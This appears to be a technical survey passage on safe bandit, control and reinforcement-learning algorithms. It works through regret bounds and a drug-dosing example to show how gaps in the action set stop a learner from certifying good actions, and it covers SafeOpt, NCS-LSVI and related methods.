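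Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh (2026), in *Rate-Optimal Regret for the Safe Learning-based Control of the Constrained Linear Quadratic Regulator*, obtain √T regret for multidimensional states and inputs. They use *chance constraints*, which require each limit to hold with at least a given probability at every step. For a Gaussian state with mean zero, this caps the variance. For example, the state stays below 1 with probability at least 95% if its variance is at most about 0.37.

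Their algorithm chooses the joint covariance of state and input that looks best under optimistic estimates. It then mixes this with the covariance under zero input until it can certify that the result is safe, much as ROFUL shortens an action towards the origin. This requires the zero-input policy to be stable and to satisfy the limits with some slack. The algorithm changes its target covariance slowly so that the true covariance stays close to it at every step.

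The exploration starts with a phase of random inputs, which gives a first estimate of F and G. After that, the disturbances keep moving the state in every direction, because the paper assumes that they have positive variance in all directions. The chosen policy can also include random inputs. Each new state gives noisy information about the dynamics that determine whether the limits hold. On the diamond, by contrast, x₂ changes only when the learner changes it, and near the tip every such change lowers the reward.

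The change to chance constraints matters for this result because some steps of the analysis don't carry over directly to *robust* constraints, which must hold for every possible disturbance. For robust constraints in several dimensions, the best earlier guarantee that Hutchinson, Jiang and Alizadeh cite is T^{2/3}.

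## What happens when the region has gaps or separate pieces?

Suppose a clinic can give a drug as a liquid, in any dose from 0 to 1/2, or as a tablet with a dose of exactly 1. The reward equals the dose x. The toxicity a·x must not exceed 1, and readings of it have noise with standard deviation 1. The clinic knows that a is between 0 and 2, so it knows from the start that every liquid dose is safe. The tablet is safe only if a is at most 1.

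If a = 0.9, the tablet has a slack of 0.1. Until the clinic can approve it, the best choice is a liquid dose of 1/2, which is also the most informative. After n patients at that dose, the estimate of a has a standard error of 2/√n. Suppose the clinic approves the tablet once the estimate plus two standard errors is at most 1. If the estimate is exactly 0.9, this takes 1,600 patients, because 4/√1,600 = 0.1. Each patient loses 1/2, so the regret reaches 800 and then stops growing. The confidence radius from the linear model, which has to hold in all rounds at once, raises the number of patients to about 12,600. Any learner that is safe with probability 95% for every a needs at least about 660 patients to have an even chance of reaching the tablet.

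If a = 1, the tablet is safe but has no slack, and the clinic can never approve it. If a were 1 + ε instead, the tablet would be unsafe. By Pinsker's inequality, the probability that the clinic ever gives the tablet differs between the two cases by at most ε√T/4. A safe learner gives the tablet with probability at most δ when a = 1 + ε. This holds for every positive ε, so the probability is also at most δ when a = 1. The regret is therefore at least T/2 with probability at least 1 − δ.

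| Toxicity a | Patients needed to approve the tablet | Regret over a million patients |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1,600 | 800 |
| 0.99 | 160,000 | 80,000 |
| 0.999 | 16 million | 500,000 |
| 1 | never enough | 500,000 |
| 1.01 | tablet is unsafe | 0 |

For any fixed a other than 1, the regret eventually stops growing. But a worst-case guarantee has to hold for every a, so no algorithm can guarantee sublinear regret here.

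### Filling the gap

If the liquid covers every dose from 0 to 1 and a = 1, the clinic can give patient t a dose of about 1 − 2/√t. The losses then add up to about 4√T, or 4,000 for a million patients. ROFUL works this way. With the gap, its target would still be the tablet, but the largest scaled-down version it could certify as safe would be the liquid dose of 1/2 in every round.

Filling only part of the gap can help, but it moves the worst case to a different value of a. Suppose a stronger liquid covers doses from 0.9 to 1. If a = 1, previously the bad value, the clinic can approve the dose of 0.9 after about 1,300 patients and then move up gradually, so the regret is about 650 plus a term of order √T. But if a = 10/9, the dose of 0.9 is the only safe one in the upper range and has no slack, so the clinic can never approve it and loses 0.4 per patient.

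### Weighing loss against information

Sridharan and Yoo, in *Online Learning with Unknown Constraints*, give a general account of when a learner can expand its safe set without incurring too much regret. As with OSOCO, the learner sees each loss function in full after acting, and only the constraint feedback is noisy. An action x is safe if f*(x) ≤ 0, where f* is an unknown function from a known class F. The paper's setting also includes a context in each round, such as a patient's age, but the formulas below omit it.

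The algorithm combines two existing methods, which the paper treats as black boxes or *oracles*:

- The *regression oracle* predicts the constraint value at each played action, with a total squared error of at most Reg_OR. The learner keeps every function in F that stays close enough to these predictions. The functions it keeps serve as the confidence set and define the optimistic and pessimistic sets.
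- The *learning oracle* receives the optimistic set and recommends a probability distribution over its actions. It doesn't consider safety beyond that. Its regret is at most Reg_OL.

The recommended actions may be unsafe, so a map M turns the recommendation into a distribution over the pessimistic set. With linear constraints, M can shrink each action towards the known safe action.

The cost of this replacement depends on what the learner finds out in return. For any action, call the difference between the highest and lowest plausible constraint values its *width*. For a positive number κ, define

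V_κ = (extra loss from using M) − κ · (average width at the action played),

where the extra loss is for the worst possible loss function in that round. V_κ is at most zero if the learner gives up reward only when it plays actions whose constraint values are still uncertain enough. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, every action is safe and

R_T ≤ Σ V_κ + κ(αT + 20·Reg_OR·E(α)/α) + Reg_OL + √(2T log(1/δ))

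for every positive κ and α. Here E(α) is the *eluder dimension*. Roughly, it is the length of the longest sequence of actions in which the values at earlier actions never determine the next value to within α. For linear functions in d dimensions, E(α) is of order d log(1/α) and Reg_OR is of order d log T. With α near 1/√T, the term in brackets is then of order √T, up to logarithms. So if some fixed κ keeps V_κ at or below zero and the learning oracle has √T regret, the total is also of order √T. For linear losses and a linear constraint with slack b at the origin, Sridharan and Yoo obtain regret of order (d/b)√T, up to logarithms.

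The best κ is known only in hindsight. The paper suggests using a bandit algorithm to choose among the values 1, 2, 4 and so on up to √T. This adds a term of order √(T log T) to the regret.

In the tablet example with a = 1, the learning oracle soon recommends the tablet. The best that any map can do is to replace it with the liquid dose of 1/2, at an extra loss of 1/2. After t patients, the plausible values of a span about 8/√t, so the width at that dose is about 4/√t. Hence

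V_κ ≈ 1/2 − 4κ/√t.

For any fixed κ, the per-round term tends to 1/2, so its sum over T rounds is close to T/2. If the liquid fills the gap, the extra loss is about 2/√t and the width is about 4/√t, so κ = 1/2 is enough to keep V_κ near zero.

The learner needs the map only because every action has to be safe. If it only has to limit the total violation, it can follow the learning oracle directly. Its regret is at most Reg_OL, and its total violation is at most the term in brackets. In the example, the clinic would start with the tablet. If a = 1 + ε, the clinic needs about 4/ε² patients to notice the excess, which by then totals about 4/ε. Over a million patients, the worst case is about 2,000 units of excess toxicity, compared with 500,000 units of lost benefit under per-round safety.

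### Safe sets that cannot grow

Suppose a second drug comes only as a tablet with a dose of 1, and its toxicity per unit is somewhere between 0 and 2. Readings for the first drug give no information about the second, so the clinic can never approve the second drug, even if its toxicity per unit is only 0.1. If it has the same benefit per unit as the first drug, whose liquid doses stop at 1/2, the clinic loses 1/2 per patient. With one drug, this happened only when the slack was zero.

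Sridharan and Yoo call a safe set P* *non-expandable* if, for each action outside P*, some function in F agrees with f* everywhere on P* but makes that action unsafe. They prove that if every action in P* also has a loss at least c* higher than that of the best safe action, the regret is at least c*T. The proof gives the learner all of P* at the start. Readings there can at best reveal f* on P*, which isn't enough to certify any other action. The argument assumes that a safe learner plays only certified actions and doesn't use its permitted failure probability to try others.

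A further theorem shows that no safe algorithm has sublinear regret if, for every map the learner could use, the average of V_κ stays above zero as T goes to infinity. This lower bound is asymptotic. It can show that a problem has linear regret, but it doesn't give a rate for a finite horizon or distinguish √T from T^{2/3}.

The single-drug example narrowly fails the definition of a non-expandable set, because knowing exactly that a = 1 would certify the tablet, although no finite number of noisy readings can. The proof of the asymptotic theorem does not handle this case, because it relies on the assumption that any action that is safe under every function left in the limit enters the pessimistic set at some finite time. The regret in the example is still linear, by the direct argument with a = 1 + ε.

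The problem disappears if the candidate functions differ by some minimum amount. For finite lists of actions, Sridharan and Yoo assume that any two functions in F differ by at least Δ₀ at some action that is safe from the start. The learner can then play the most informative safe action until only one function remains, and κ = 1/Δ₀ is large enough. If the clinic knew that a was 0.9, 1 or 1.1, the average readings at dose 1/2 would differ by at least 0.05 between any two of these values. The clinic could then rule out 1.1 and approve the tablet even with zero slack.

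### When a small error removes a good action

A car approaching an intersection can wait for traffic to pass or accelerate and merge ahead of it, but speeds in between would lead to a collision. *Provably Efficient RL for Linear MDPs under Instantaneous Safety Constraints* (Roknilamouki, Ghosh and colleagues, 2025) uses this example to motivate a study of reinforcement learning, in which each action also affects what happens next. The learner goes through K episodes of H steps each. A set of d numbers, called *features*, describes each pair of state and action. The mean reward, mean cost and transition probabilities are linear in these features. The cost must not exceed τ at any step, and the learner knows a zero-cost action for every state.

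Gaps cause another difficulty in this setting. To choose an action, the learner estimates the value of the states that may follow, which is the highest total reward it expects from actions it considers safe. The regret proof requires error bounds that hold for every value function the learner might compute. These bounds come from a finite list of functions, chosen so that each of these value functions is close to one on the list. The length of the shortest such list is the *covering number*, and its logarithm appears in the confidence radius.

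When the set of actions is fixed, a small change in the estimates changes the values only slightly, but when the learner also estimates the safe set, a small change can remove the best action from it. If the features form a star-shaped set around the known safe action, the learner can still choose an action in the same direction as the lost one but slightly closer to the safe action, so the value falls only slightly. The next best action may be far away if the set has a gap.

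Roknilamouki and colleagues show this with actions in [0, 1/3] and [2/3, 1], where the value of an action is the action itself. States are numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on, and action x in state s costs γ·s·x. If the cost limit τ is 0.6, then in state 1, γ = 0.89 allows actions up to 0.674. At γ = 0.91 the cap is 0.659, which lies in the gap, so the best safe action drops to 1/3. The same drop occurs at γ = 0.45 in state 2 and at γ = 0.3 in state 3. Because the drop happens at a different γ in each state, the covering number is at least the number of states. With infinitely many states, the covering number is infinite and the proof gives no bound.

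This step can go wrong even for star-shaped sets. According to Roknilamouki and colleagues, an earlier analysis by Amani, Thrampoulidis and Yang used a covering bound that is valid only for a fixed action set. Correcting this adds a factor of √log(1/τ) to the regret bound.

### The Local Point Assumption

To allow gaps, Roknilamouki and colleagues replace the star shape with the *Local Point Assumption*, which has two parts:

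1. Around the known safe action, the feature set contains a full ball of radius ε within the hyperplane on which all the features lie. The radius is small enough that every action in the ball is safe.
2. If an action costs between τ − ι and τ, the feature set also contains the part of the segment from that action towards the known safe action on which the cost is at least τ − ι.

The second part lets a learner approach the limit gradually over the last stretch, and the set can have any shape elsewhere. In the tablet example, this condition fails at a = 1 because there are no doses just below the tablet. At a = 0.9 it holds for any ι below 0.1, since the tablet's toxicity is then below the range in which the condition applies. The assumption therefore depends on the unknown cost parameters, so a learner can't check it from the action set alone. It also isn't simply weaker than the star-shape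 assumption, because a star-shaped set doesn't have to contain a ball.

The algorithm, NCS-LSVI (non-convex safe least squares value iteration), starts with K′ episodes of pure exploration, in which it plays random actions at distance ε from the known safe one. This exploration is meant to stabilize the estimated safe set, whereas Safe-LUCB explored first to certify the best action. After this phase, with high probability, every action whose cost is at most τ − ι stays in the set when the estimates change slightly. Only actions close to the limit can drop out, and the second part of the assumption guarantees each of those a nearby replacement. This limits the covering number.

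For a star-shaped set, K′ can be zero, and the regret is of order

(1 + 1/τ) √(log(1/τ) · d³H⁴K),

up to other logarithmic factors. Under the Local Point Assumption, the bound has the same form plus K′H for the exploration phase. The theorem requires K′ to be at least

(2d/ε²)(16β²/ι² − λ),

and also at least (8d/ε²) log(dH/δ), where β is the radius of the confidence set for the costs. For fixed ε and ι, K′ grows only logarithmically with K, so the regret is of order √K in both cases.

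The exploration phase can still be very long. With two features, three steps per episode, a million episodes, λ = 1, δ = 0.05 and a noise scale of 0.3, β is about 3.2. If ε = 0.3 and ι = 0.2, the formula requires about 187,000 exploration episodes. If both are 0.1, it requires 6.7 million, which is more than the whole horizon. The learner also has to know ε and ι, or lower bounds on them, in advance. The covering example rules out one method of proof, but it isn't a lower bound on regret, so it doesn't prove that any of this exploration is unavoidable.

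In a simulation of the merging car, a separate module blocked the speeds that would cause a collision, and the learner had to find out how to stay in its lane. It never left the lane, and its regret was sublinear with 2,000 exploration episodes. But the paper's appendix gives a total of only 1,000 episodes, so one of these numbers must be wrong.

### Comparing only with what the learner can reach

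With a linear constraint, the learner can work out the toxicity of a large dose from readings at a much smaller dose of the same drug. Without linearity, it can draw conclusions only about nearby actions. Sui, Gotovos and colleagues (2015) study this case in *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes*, using an algorithm called SafeOpt. A *Gaussian process* is a probability distribution over functions in which nearby inputs tend to have similar outputs. It gives an estimate and an error bar for every action. In this paper, the safety constraint applies to the reward f itself, which must stay above a threshold h and changes by at most L per unit of distance.

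If the learner knows the value at a safe action x′ to within ε, it can certify every action x for which

f(x′) − ε − L·(distance from x′ to x) ≥ h.

The newly certified actions can then certify others. Repeating this step until nothing new appears gives the *reachable set*.

For the tablet, the slack 1 − ax replaces f − h in the rule, and L = 2. If a = 0.9, the slack at dose 1/2 is 0.55, which certifies doses up to 0.775. Reaching the tablet would require a slack of 1 at dose 1/2, which is impossible for any positive a. Under the linear model, by contrast, the tablet was approved after 1,600 patients. If the liquid fills the gap and ε is negligible, the certified dose rises from 0.5 to 0.775, then to 0.926, and reaches 1 in the third step.

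Every safe algorithm would have linear regret against a better action on the far side of an unsafe stretch, so Sui and colleagues compare SafeOpt only with the best action in the reachable set. Later work keeps this benchmark. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) defines its target as the best action in the set found by expanding repeatedly from a safe starting point, and *Safe Bayesian optimization across noise models via scenario programming* (2025) proves optimality only within a reachable set. *GoSafe* (2021), a method for robots, is guaranteed to find the global optimum only if that optimum is also the best point in the safely reachable set.

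SafeOpt's guarantee is also about finding a good action, not total regret. After enough rounds, it identifies an action whose expected reward is within ε of the best reachable one. Apart from factors that depend on the Gaussian process, the number of rounds needed is proportional to the number of reachable actions divided by ε². In each round, SafeOpt samples the most uncertain action among those that might be optimal and those that might expand the safe set. The actions that might expand the safe set can include very poor ones.

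Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with a greedier method that always picks the certified action with the highest plausible reward. On 100 random functions, each with 100 starting points, SafeOpt came closer on average to the best reachable value within 100 rounds. The greedier method sometimes got stuck at a local optimum because expanding the certified set would have meant sampling low-reward actions near the threshold.

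### One variable that controls safety

SafeOpt has to explore the whole reachable set because the optimum could be anywhere in it. *No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) avoids this by assuming that increasing one variable s, between 0 and 1, always makes an action more dangerous. In a drug trial, s could be the dose of one drug, while x stands for the other drugs. An action (s, x) is safe if g(s, x) ≤ h, and setting s = 0 is safe for every x. The reward f(s, x) doesn't have to increase with s.

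For each x, the safe values of s then form a single interval that starts at 0. The safe region can have separate pieces as x varies, but each piece contains a known safe action. Every part of the region is therefore reachable, so Losalka and Scarlett can measure regret against the best safe action overall.

Their algorithm, M-SafeOpt, keeps track of the highest certified s and the highest possibly safe s for each x. It drops x if even the most favourable reward up to the second value is lower than a reward it is already sure of elsewhere. It also increases s only where doing so might improve on the best reward found so far. With high probability, the regret is of order

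(1 + L_f/L_g) (β_g √(Tγ_g) + β_f √(Tγ_f)).

L_f is the fastest rate at which the reward can rise with s, and L_g is the slowest rate at which the danger rises. β_f and β_g are confidence radii, while γ_f and γ_g measure how much T readings can reveal about each function. For the very smooth functions described by a squared exponential kernel, the β and γ terms grow only polylogarithmically in T, so the regret is of order √T up to logarithmic factors.

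The ratio L_f/L_g converts an error in g into lost reward. If the learner knows g only to within e, it may have to stop e/L_g short of the best s, which reduces the reward by at most L_f·e/L_g. In the original one-drug clinic, where reward rises at rate 1 and toxicity at rate 0.8, the ratio is 1.25.

Losalka and Scarlett argue that both rates need some bounds, since without them a region with no gaps can cause the same trouble as one with gaps. If g is nearly flat at h − 0.01, just below the limit h, the learner must estimate g to within 0.01 before it can move on. With unit noise and a margin of two standard errors, that takes about 40,000 readings. A jump in the reward is worse. Suppose g(s) = s, the limit is 1, and the reward is s/2 except at s = 1, where it is 1. The learner can get ever closer to s = 1 but never certify it, so it loses at least 1/2 per round, as with the tablet.

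In a simulated trial of two drugs over 80 rounds, M-SafeOpt sampled no unsafe doses and its average regret fell steadily. A version of SafeOpt with a separate safety function kept returning to poor doses near the limit. The readings had no noise, and M-SafeOpt received values of L_f and L_g computed from the true functions, so the test was easier than a real trial.
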